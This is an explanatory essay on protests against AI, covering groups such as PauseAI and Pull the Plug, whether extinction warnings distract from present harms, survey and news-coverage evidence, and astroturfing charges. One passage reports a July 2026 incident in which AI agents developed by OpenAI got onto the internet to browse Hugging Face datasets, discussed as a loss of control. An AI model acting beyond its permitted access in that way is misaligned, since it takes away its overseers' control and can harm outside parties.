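# Protests Against AI: Whether They Distract, and How Public Opinion Reaches AI Policy

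## Who protests against AI, and why critics call it a distraction

Protests against artificial intelligence (AI) are marches, blockades, walkouts and hunger strikes by people who want governments or companies to slow, stop or regulate the technology. They began in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, when two to five people at a time stood outside company offices in Brussels and London. By November 2026, organisers could bring several hundred people to Downing Street, or a thousand by some reports. The protesters disagree about what is wrong with AI. Some think future systems could kill everyone. Others object to what AI already does to jobs, art and privacy. Many simply do not want their town to have a data centre at its edge, which is a warehouse of computers that trains and runs AI models.

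Critics call the protests a distraction from real problems, a stunt, or a poor use of time. Supporters reply that lawmakers will leave AI companies alone until voters demand action.

One side of the main division among the protesters worries about *existential risk*, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A driver can learn from denting a car door but not from dying in a crash, so these protesters want precautions before there is any accident to study. A marcher named Chris gave a common version of the worry in *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. He admitted that it sounds like science fiction, but said that within a year or two companies might go straight past human-level AI to something much stronger, which could do "really crazy things" if it did not share human values.

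*Present harms* are the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, fraud, lost jobs and the burden data centres place on nearby communities. For example, a scammer might clone a man's voice and use it to trick his grandmother into wiring her savings.

### The groups and their demands

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 after putting his job on hold, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. *Rag-tag group* (Volpicelli, 2023) describes its first protest, on 23 May, when five members gathered outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, one with a placard that read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable". PauseAI (2023) chose Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It asked governments to hold a summit on the risks of AI and to pause development until they were prepared. Britain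 held such a summit at Bletchley Park that November, and PauseAI protested outside that too. The Brussels protest probably did little to bring about the summit, but the demand for one was less eccentric than the small turnout suggested.

In this debate, a *pause* means a halt to the development of more capable general-purpose AI, usually by international treaty. It would apply to *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and not to existing products. *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British chapter's own account from 2026, gives the details. An international AI Safety Agency would decide when companies may build more powerful systems, and any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman one. Enforcement would rely on the small number of firms that make AI chips. In *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, Foot (2026) quoted the chapter's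 director, Joseph Miller, on how little ordinary people would have to do compared with climate policy: "We are just asking not to develop the next generation of AI." The treaty was still the central demand when PauseAI UK marched in November 2026, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS.

PauseAI holds only lawful protests. Its chapters in Britain, France and Germany belong to one federation, while PauseAI US, led by the former animal welfare activist Holly Elmore, is independent and cooperates with them only informally.

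Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started Stop AI in 2024 because, according to PauseAI, PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. Stop AI wants a permanent end to attempts to build human-level AI. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (November 2025) reports that police arrested three members who had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in February 2025, and that Reichstadter joined a hunger strike outside AI company offices that September. It also reports that members have disrupted events where AI safety researchers and their allies were speaking. In November 2025, Stop AI warned the authorities about a senior member who, it alleged, had renounced nonviolence. After a man attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the violence and said the suspect had never been a member,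 according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

In Britain, a second campaign focuses on present harms. Frieda Lurken, who helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a film story editor, set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, they want legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which a panel of ordinary residents hears evidence and decides how AI should develop. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists complaints about misinformation, surveillance, copyright and the environment, but does not mention human extinction. The sign-up form lets marchers choose a bloc, such as climate, anti-racist, trade union or student.

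American protest has taken a similar turn. In August 2026, climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched a non-profit called Irreplaceable. On 20 October it held a walkout, with rallies across 50 US cities and campuses, to demand a freeze on AI development until the public and Congress can set limits (KQED, *‘Freeze AI Now’*, 2026). The partners in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* include National Nurses United and the climate group Sunrise Movement, but also Stop the AI Race. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) covered that group's earlier rally at a software conference.

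Residents who oppose data centres often have no position on AI as such. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Royle, 2026), a report for the left-wing paper Socialist Worker, describes 35 people who had come to London by coach from north Devon. The energy company XLinks wants to build a data centre and a battery plant near their town, Great Torrington. One of them, a farmer and councillor, feared for the water supply after a drought, although XLinks says that its closed-loop cooling will not drain it. Campaigners from Brick Lane in east London objected to a data centre on an old brewery site because they fear that the scheme, which also includes offices and luxury housing, will speed up gentrification.

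"Anti-AI" is an imprecise label. PauseAI supporters complained when Transformer called them that, since many of them work in technology and like most of it.

### How many people turn up

| Date | Place | Organiser | Turnout | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | Microsoft office, Brussels | PauseAI | 5 | Volpicelli |
| 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | PauseAI UK | 2 | Foot |
| Summer 2025 | London | PauseAI | A few dozen | Transformer |
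| 28 February 2026 | King's Cross, London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | About 300 at the peak | Transformer |
| 17 September 2026 | Dreamforce conference, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 20 October 2026 | OpenAI office, San Francisco (one site of a national walkout) | Irreplaceable | About two dozen | KQED |
| 21 November 2026 | BBC to Downing Street, London | PauseAI UK | "Hundreds" to about 1,000 | Anadolu Ajansı; CiudadCCS |
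| 5 December 2026 | BBC to Downing Street, London | Pull the Plug, Extinction Rebellion | Hundreds | Royle |

Counts of the February march differ widely. Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a mocking column in the Spectator, put the warm-up rally at 100. PauseAI (2026) announced more than 300, and Pull the Plug claimed 500 over the whole day. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), one of the group's volunteers remembered marching with "thousands of other people". About 300 is the safest estimate, because the organisers' press release and an outside reporter roughly agree on it.

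The November figure is less certain. CiudadCCS put attendance at around 1,000, as did Mills (2026) in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, which added that PauseAI described the rally as its largest. Neither source identifies who did the counting. Anadolu reported "hundreds" in two articles with different bylines, one of them Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. The figure of 1,000 may well be the organisers' own estimate, and these reports support nothing more precise than several hundred, perhaps a thousand.

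PauseAI UK says that attendance at its protests has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, turnout would have grown from 300 in February to roughly 700 by late November, which is consistent with any of the reports. But the trend is based on only a handful of marches, and PauseAI UK says half of the February crowd belonged to Pull the Plug. The trend is also limited to London. The two rallies in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, each drew about as many people as a school class.

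### Three different charges

Critics tend to treat three complaints as one, although each could be true without the others. For example, a movement could be sincere and still crowd out better causes, or win a good law despite being paid.

The first complaint is the *distraction hypothesis*, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. Critics argue that journalists, lawmakers and the public can follow only so many worries about AI at once, and that talk of all-powerful machines makes the companies that sell AI look impressive. The blogger sayyesdono, who joined the February march, wrote in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* that the speeches contained "a lot of AI hype" and doom, which the blogger thought was the worst possible basis for a popular front.

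The same march drew the opposite complaint from a protester who had come because of extinction risk. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* describes a crowd mostly angry at billionaires, and the protester would regret having gone if journalists reported the march that way. Each camp thus suspects the other of drawing attention away from its own concern. Lurken, of Pull the Plug, told Transformer that the two concerns need not compete, and some activists do voice both. In September 2026 a Pull the Plug member interrupted a London panel to say that people fear both a 10 percent chance of extinction and drought from data centres, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Londra'daki yapay zeka etkinliğinde "yapay zeka insanlardan çalıyor" eylemi*.

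One speech that raises both fears does not show whether news coverage or a parliamentary timetable has room for both. PauseAI UK also cannot say that its critics have misread it, because it chose to campaign on future AI rather than current harms. It did so partly because it considers the future risks more severe and partly because it expects to grow faster that way. It considers job losses important in themselves and also "a good stepping stone" towards the subject of extinction.

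The second complaint is *astroturfing*, the presentation of a paid or centrally run campaign as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. The term covers two suspicions. The first is that the warnings about AI are industry marketing. Foot reported that some sceptics saw the extinction warnings of September 2026 this way, and Miller answered that the suspicion was understandable and that he wished it were a hoax. Even if a company's claims were exaggerated, somebody could believe them and march sincerely. The second suspicion is that someone pays or directs the marchers, and settling it takes accounts and donor records. PauseAI UK has so far been funded mainly by PauseAI's international body.

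The third complaint is that protesters should put their effort into lobbying, drafting laws or doing research instead. Critics who make it accept that the protesters mean well and are worried about the right thing. The obvious comparison is with ControlAI, a British campaign group that holds no demonstrations and has persuaded members of both houses of Parliament to sign a statement on extinction risk.

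PauseAI UK does much of this as well. It gathered more than 60 politicians' signatures on an open letter to Google DeepMind in August 2025, and it helped to organise a parliamentary debate that December. It also uses its conferences to recruit for its marches, since people sign up for a talk more readily than for a protest. How much policy work marching displaces depends on who marches. Many members had never done any grassroots campaigning, and they probably would not have spent their Saturdays on policy work. The complaint applies more to organisers such as Miller, who was an AI safety researcher taking a doctorate at Oxford. It is stronger still if protest puts people off, because the marches would then harm the cause.

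### From a march to a rule

Even if all three complaints fail, the supporters' case still depends on protest having an effect through a chain of events. People protest, and journalists report it. Some readers form an opinion or come to hold one more strongly. Enough of them let it affect their vote that lawmakers or company executives notice, and somebody then writes a rule or changes a plan.

The middle of the chain depends on *salience*, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, not which side they take. Someone may dislike changing the clocks twice a year and tell pollsters so, but never choose a candidate because of it. Politicians can safely ignore that person, but they have to attend to a *constituency*, meaning voters whom they can identify as caring about an issue and who are likely to remember it at an election.

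Events in Britain in the autumn of 2026 give a rough idea of how many more people sign up for a campaign than march for it. Tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI's campaign within days in September, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2030. At most one in twenty of them marched to Downing Street in November, even if the highest estimate of the crowd is right and every marcher had signed up during those days.

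The September surge also followed the news rather than a protest, which is the pattern PauseAI UK expects. It thinks the amount of evidence people need before they worry follows a bell curve, and that advances in AI will give them that evidence. It sees changing minds as mostly work for others, and its own job as turning worry into organised pressure. If so, a finding that worried people do not vote on AI would undermine this strategy much more than an experiment showing that marches persuade nobody.

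PauseAI UK describes two ways the pressure might work. In the first, it becomes a lobby like the American sugar industry's, with 10,000 volunteers, 20 of them ready to visit each member of Parliament (though 20 for each of Britain's 650 seats would take 13,000). This route needs no majority and little press coverage. In the second, a serious but survivable AI disaster acts as a *trigger event* (an accident, scandal or revelation that suddenly raises public concern), and a million people march on Westminster. If the marches grew from a thousand people and doubled every seven months, they would not reach a million until 2032, so the plan relies on the disaster.

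Protesters sometimes appeal directly to AI companies instead of voters. In February they asked the heads of these companies to say publicly that they support a pause. According to PauseAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already done so in principle. An executive gives up little by making such a statement while rival companies continue their work.

The coalition's policy demands may conflict. The February marchers asked the British government both to carry out the decisions of binding citizens' assemblies and to back a global pause on frontier research, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). An assembly could hear the evidence and vote against a pause.

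## Whether fear of extinction crowds out present harms

The distraction hypothesis is a little older than the protests. On 28 March 2023, eight weeks before PauseAI's first demonstration in Brussels, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The non-profit, which works on catastrophic risks, asked for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 2,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

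The first critics replied within three days. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. (*Stochastic Parrots* was their 2021 paper on the language models behind chatbots.) They complained that the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the flood of synthetic media and the growing power of a few firms. They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds" because they blame the people who build and use these systems for the damage, not the machines. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, said in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that the letter "distracts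 from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

The dispute grew after May 2023, when hundreds of AI executives and researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature*'s editors responded with an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". They compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted in Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*).

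Alex Hanna, a colleague of Timnit Gebru's, and the linguist Emily Bender made the fullest case that fear of extinction crowds out present harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and software that helps employers underpay their staff. They accused company laboratories of publishing pseudoscience that points regulators towards imaginary scenarios. As one result, they cited the voluntary commitments that AI executives made to President Biden in summer 2023, which they called toothless.

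These critics claim that attention is scarce and that warnings of extinction are marketing. One claim can be true without the other. A newspaper with a single technology reporter may have to choose between covering extinction risk and covering biased hiring software in a given week, even if everyone involved is honest.

Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, rejects the idea that dealing with a possible disaster can wait because it is unlikely. He argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could kill everyone. The 10 percent estimate that led people to turn to PauseAI in September 2026 is a million times higher. Price acknowledges the objection that his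 rule would let anyone block anything by imagining a big enough catastrophe, but he answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny.

His argument works against Nature's editors, who wanted talk of extinction to stop. It works less well against a critic who would accept ten of a regulator's hundred staff working on extinction but not ninety. Price would rather have one community work on both present harms and extinction, and Brauner and Chan likewise argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that fixing current problems could help prevent extinction. Whether institutions actually manage to work on both is a factual question.

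### The premises of the distraction argument

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the distraction argument as a set of premises, because critics had made it mostly in newspapers, blogs and interviews, and hardly ever in academic work. In this reconstruction, talk of existential risk raises hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, lets AI companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. A further premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract people from present harms.

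Swoboda and colleagues find most of this unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so they have a stake in the answer.

They accept that investment rose sharply. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. But they see no evidence that fear caused the increase, and they think ChatGPT explains both the increase and the fear. They are surely right about most of this, because investors who had seen what ChatGPT could do didn't need a warning of human extinction to see that it might sell.

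On the dominance of executives, they note that academics, politicians and civil society groups also signed the extinction statement. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have long had influence with government too, but they usually played risks down. The comparison helps the critics in one respect, because AI executives have instead warned that their products might cause human extinction, and that behaviour needs an explanation.

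The evidence on how AI companies frame risk is thin on both sides. Swoboda and colleagues mention two episodes from 2024. In February, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. In July, whistleblowers at OpenAI alleged that the company's contracts stopped staff from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that advertised itself by talking about danger would have little reason to silence its staff, unless it wanted to choose which dangers people heard about. Two episodes from one year are too few to establish what AI companies usually talk about.

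The premise that fear of extinction distracts politicians from present harms has the least support. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. Around the same time, he vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because he feared that it would burden the state's AI companies. A year later he signed a milder law on frontier AI, so he acted on both concerns. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

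Even if all four effects occurred, attention to one problem need not reduce attention to another. To support this point, Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on a single analysis by Grunewald (2023), who found that Google searches about AI ethics held steady or grew while extinction was in the news. They also concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, a company worried about bias might spend its safety budget on removing racist material from its training data, which would do little to stop a system that had escaped human control.

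### Alarm as marketing, and protest as free advertising

The critics of 2023 mostly complained about executives and academics. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (November 2026), Luccioni and LaCroix extend the complaint to protesters. They sympathise with many of the protesters' grievances but believe that the protests help the companies.

They begin with the ambiguity of the word "AI", which can mean a program that looks for tumours in scans, a chatbot, the data centre behind it, or a superintelligence that nobody has built. These have little in common, so a claim about one may not hold for another. Posters at anti-AI protests show killer robots, surveillance cameras and statistics about the water that chatbots use. Hanna and Bender had already called the term ambiguous. Bender went further in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), saying that companies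 use it to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

Luccioni and LaCroix argue that using a single word for all these things encourages people to imagine an independent agent with wishes of its own. People then fear the agent, they say, and forget the firm that built it. They call this fear a *moral panic*, a term they take from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's 1972 book about mods and rockers, two British youth groups whose seaside scuffles had filled the newspapers.

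In Cohen's model, a panic starts with a fairly minor incident, which the press exaggerates. Politicians and other public figures condemn the culprits as a threat to society's values. Experts then offer diagnoses and remedies, and the authorities respond with harsher policing, surveillance or new laws, which often outlive the panic. The culprits, whom Cohen called folk devils, usually belong to a group with little power. Anger at them draws attention away from the failures that made people anxious.

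Luccioni and LaCroix think that the panic about AI reverses this model, because the people raising the alarm are the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the AI companies, and the folk devil is an imaginary version of their own product. A warning that a product could destroy the world implies that it is immensely powerful and valuable. It also helps the companies argue that they need capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules to build it safely and before China does. If governments respond by requiring expensive licences, the largest firms can afford them, but smaller competitors may not be able to.

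On this account, people who protest against AI as an all-powerful machine are advertising it. Luccioni and LaCroix add that laws against "AI" are bound to fail because the word does not refer to a single class of technology that could be regulated.

Parts of the marketing claim date back to 2023, when The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* pointed out that competitors could copy OpenAI's methods from published research, which gave established companies a reason to welcome rules. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) applied the idea to system cards, the documents companies voluntarily publish to describe a new model's training and failures. GPT-4's card told an alarming story about the model but left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped it. The article suggested that such stories may be "the best advertising money can't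 buy".

That criticism of the card is fair, and readers of any such story have good reason to ask what the humans were doing. The marketing claim has several problems as a general explanation of the alarm.

The term "moral panic" means outrage far out of proportion to the harm, so nobody can know that fear of extinction is a moral panic without first knowing how likely extinction is. Luccioni and LaCroix correctly say that extinction scenarios are speculative, but a speculative danger can still be large.

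Many of the people raising the alarm have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, who shares a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise the technology industry freely. Luccioni and LaCroix mention that revered researchers have issued warnings, but they still treat company leaders as the main source of the alarm and do not count who said what. PauseAI asks the companies not to build their next product, so its campaign is unlikely to be marketing for them.

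The marketing claim also assumes that the warnings exaggerate what AI can do, which was easier to believe in 2023 than it is now. Hanna and Bender compared chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that answers a question with a random phrase. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a trial in which programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI tools, but that trial, from early 2025, tested much weaker systems.

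Luccioni and LaCroix also discuss an incident from July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI had developed got onto the internet to look at datasets on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. They complain that words like "rogue" and "autonomous" made a corporate security failure sound like a quirk of the machine. They are right that OpenAI should answer for the failure, even if its agents acted independently. But people whom such agents could harm still need to know that they can act this way. The incident was both a present harm of the sort critics want regulators to deal with and a small example of the loss of control that PauseAI fears.

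The industry's political spending is also hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of AI serves the industry as a whole. Some technology investors and executives have funded super PACs, US political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, to defeat politicians who want to regulate AI. If alarm weakened the case for regulation, as Nature's editors thought, AI companies ought to be pleased when lawmakers become alarmed. Fear could still serve part of the industry, because companies have competing interests. A large company might quietly welcome a licence that its smaller rivals cannot afford, while those rivals' investors pay to stop it.

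*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) raised a different doubt, about whether the executives who signed the extinction statement were sincere. It argued that if they thought current AI or its immediate successors might wipe everyone out, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. An executive can answer that a less careful rival would carry on. The protesters don't need this defence because they agree that the companies should stop.

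Luccioni and LaCroix make a theoretical argument and do not measure how protests affect a company's value or public beliefs about its products. It is also unclear whether regulation needs a single definition of AI. Governments set speed limits even though the word "vehicle" covers both mopeds and lorries. Biden's executive order required reports on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Luccioni and LaCroix reply that this threshold was out of date almost immediately, but it is easier to update a number than to supply a missing definition. PauseAI's treaty would likewise cover only the training of more capable general-purpose models.

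Their advice to name the technology is still useful to protesters. A council can vote on "No data centre on this field" but not on the slogan in their title. They also count resistance to data centres, strikes and copyright lawsuits as direct responses to real problems, so their criticism applies mainly to protests about runaway machines.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction hypothesis on the public. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three *survey experiments*, in which researchers randomly show people different material and compare their answers. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Study 1 surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 surveyed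 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and Study 3 surveyed 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody could take part twice. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose a result afterward and claim to have predicted it.

One group read the headlines and opening text of five articles about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that any difference between groups would come from the content rather than a particular newspaper's style.

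Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In Study 1, they rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each problem. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this rating might mix up how probable a harm is with how much it would matter, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 included all three ratings.

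The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
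| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of an effect at least this large arising by chance if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests three or four p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance alone, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

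After reading the headlines, people thought AI was more capable of causing catastrophe. This gives Luccioni and LaCroix some support, since warnings of extinction do seem to make AI look more powerful. But people did not think AI was less capable of immediate harm, and in Study 1 they thought it was more capable, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale.

The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the awkward result. On a ten-point scale, this is as if about four in ten readers had each lowered their rating of the impact of immediate harms by one point. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but too close to it for the difference to matter. On this study alone, a supporter of the distraction hypothesis could reasonably claim some evidence. The effect would also be easy to explain, since a biased loan decision may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end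 of humanity.

However, the effect did not recur in Study 3, where the rating rose slightly. Based on the published p-value, the true effect in that study was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, a range that excludes a fall of 0.42. Study 3 was also larger, and each participant rated every statement, whereas participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement from each category. The fall in Study 2 was therefore probably due to chance. The main remaining doubt is that half of the people in Study 2 were British and everybody in Study 3 was American, so Study 3 could have missed an effect confined to Britain.

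Participants in Study 3 thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. Protesters who warn about extinction are therefore speaking to a public that is still aware of present harms such as deepfakes.

A more basic limitation of the experiment is that participants can give every harm a ten, since rating one highly doesn't lower the others. An editor has only one front page, and a minister has limited parliamentary time. Someone who rates both dangers highly may still write to their MP about only one. The study therefore shows that people can worry about more than one thing at a time, which is reassuring but perhaps unsurprising. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) likewise observe in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the experiment leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

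Participants also answered right after reading five headlines, so the results don't measure the effect of seeing such headlines for a year. The headlines were about the risk itself rather than protests over it, and people may react differently when the warning comes from protesters they find irritating.

### What happens in newsrooms, parliaments and summits

In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a group of academic ethicists criticises technology leaders for predicting distant disasters and reporters for inviting these predictions. If the ethicists are right, we would expect extinction to get a lot of news coverage.

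Fear of extinction takes up rather little of the news coverage of AI harms. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used an AI model to summarise the harms in 16,312 articles that described any. Of these articles, 50.6 percent covered societal risks, 32.9 percent covered risks to legal and other rights, and 7.24 percent covered existential risks. Environmental harms ranked even lower.

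The same researchers looked more closely at six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). In the United States, 37.3 percent of articles about AI's harms covered social, economic or environmental problems, and 31.1 percent covered deliberate misuse. Another 20 percent covered safety failures and limitations, a category that combines ordinary malfunctions with loss of control. In that category, left-leaning outlets tended to write about weak chatbot guardrails and right-leaning outlets about extinction.

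Political preferences explain how outlets covered present harms better than a shortage of space does. If extinction stories had crowded out present harms, right-leaning outlets should have neglected those harms. They did publish proportionally fewer articles on social, economic and environmental harms (25.7 percent, against 36.7 percent for left-leaning outlets). But they had the highest share on discrimination and toxic content (36.1 percent, against 24.9 percent for left-leaning outlets). Much of this coverage concerned alleged bias against conservatives, which is not the kind of harm Gebru meant.

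These counts combine nearly three years of news, so they cannot show whether articles about bias became rarer in the weeks after the extinction statement of May 2023. They also give a front-page story and a paragraph on page 14 equal weight. The researchers could not collect most articles behind paywalls, and their data end almost two years before the alarm of September 2026. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites later work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which found growing coverage of synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, fraud and disruption to jobs. So coverage of present harms has kept growing since extinction became a mainstream subject, although it might have grown faster without the competition.

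Legislators have also continued to pass laws against present harms. Luccioni and LaCroix, who worry about distraction, list several recent ones. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 targets AI models that generate images of child sexual abuse, and a Colorado law addresses discrimination by automated hiring systems. Since August 2026, the European Union has required AI providers to mark the content their systems generate. A few examples cannot establish a trend, and a count of enacted laws by subject and year would be a better test. Even a count would need some judgement, since it would give the same weight to a law that bans one kind of deepfake and a law that licenses an entire industry.

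The best argument that fear of extinction distracts from present harms comes from international meetings. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) describe a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and the subjects that governments discuss. They reviewed 167 papers on large general-purpose models and sorted the risks and harms into 14 categories, including discrimination, privacy, the exploitation of workers and damage to the environment. They argue that the Bletchley Park summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, a set of talks among rich democracies, instead gave priority to speculative catastrophes.

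Their review measures only one side of the gap. It records what academics wrote, mostly up to the middle of 2023, but not how many hours or pages either process gave to each subject. A large academic literature on bias also doesn't prove that a summit neglected bias because of fears about extinction. But crowding out is plausible at a summit, which lasts a couple of days and has a fixed agenda. This also bears on the protesters, because PauseAI had called for such a summit.

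Swoboda and colleagues accept that the British summit at Bletchley Park emphasised existential risk, but reply that international meetings are for global problems, just as climate summits discuss global warming and not local air pollution. This division of work is reasonable if somebody else deals with the problems that summits leave out. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues doubt that this happens with AI, because the communities that suffer most from it have little say in how governments and companies develop and regulate it. For example, people jailed because of a faulty face-recognition match are not usually invited to such summits.

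Crowding out might be easier to see in funding than in speeches, because a foundation that spends more of a fixed budget on one cause must spend less on others. Grunewald reported that organisations working on AI ethics were still receiving funding in 2023, so a collapse in their funding is unlikely. However, we cannot tell from this whether they would have received more if their funders had never heard of extinction risk.

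## Who pays for the protests, and whether any are staged

Rich donors have spent heavily on studying existential risk, and this spending is the main basis for the charge that the protests are astroturfing, or fake grassroots campaigning.

Payment alone does not make a campaign fake. A trade union pays its officials and hires coaches to take members to a march, but everyone knows the union organised it. An energy company that pays actors to cheer for its power station at a council meeting is astroturfing, because the councillors think they are hearing from residents. Useful questions for telling such cases apart are who pays, who decides what the campaign says, whether the audience knows this, and whether people would turn out unpaid.

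### The "doomer industrial complex"

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Americans' distrust of AI was not organic. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". "Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. The complex supposedly consists of billionaires in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time.

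Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that want advanced AI strictly regulated or halted. She traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a few donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She concluded that the network was "a top down one".

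By her count, Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave by far the most. It replied that AI has enormous potential and unprecedented risks, and that it supports nonpartisan work to manage them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister". He added that a risk doesn't become less serious because some wealthy people believe in it.

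Little of the money donors have spent on AI risk seems to have paid for protests. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade trying to persuade elite institutions to take extinction seriously. This spending produced specialists for universities, think tanks, the federal government and AI companies. Open Philanthropy even funded research at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose offices protesters now march past.

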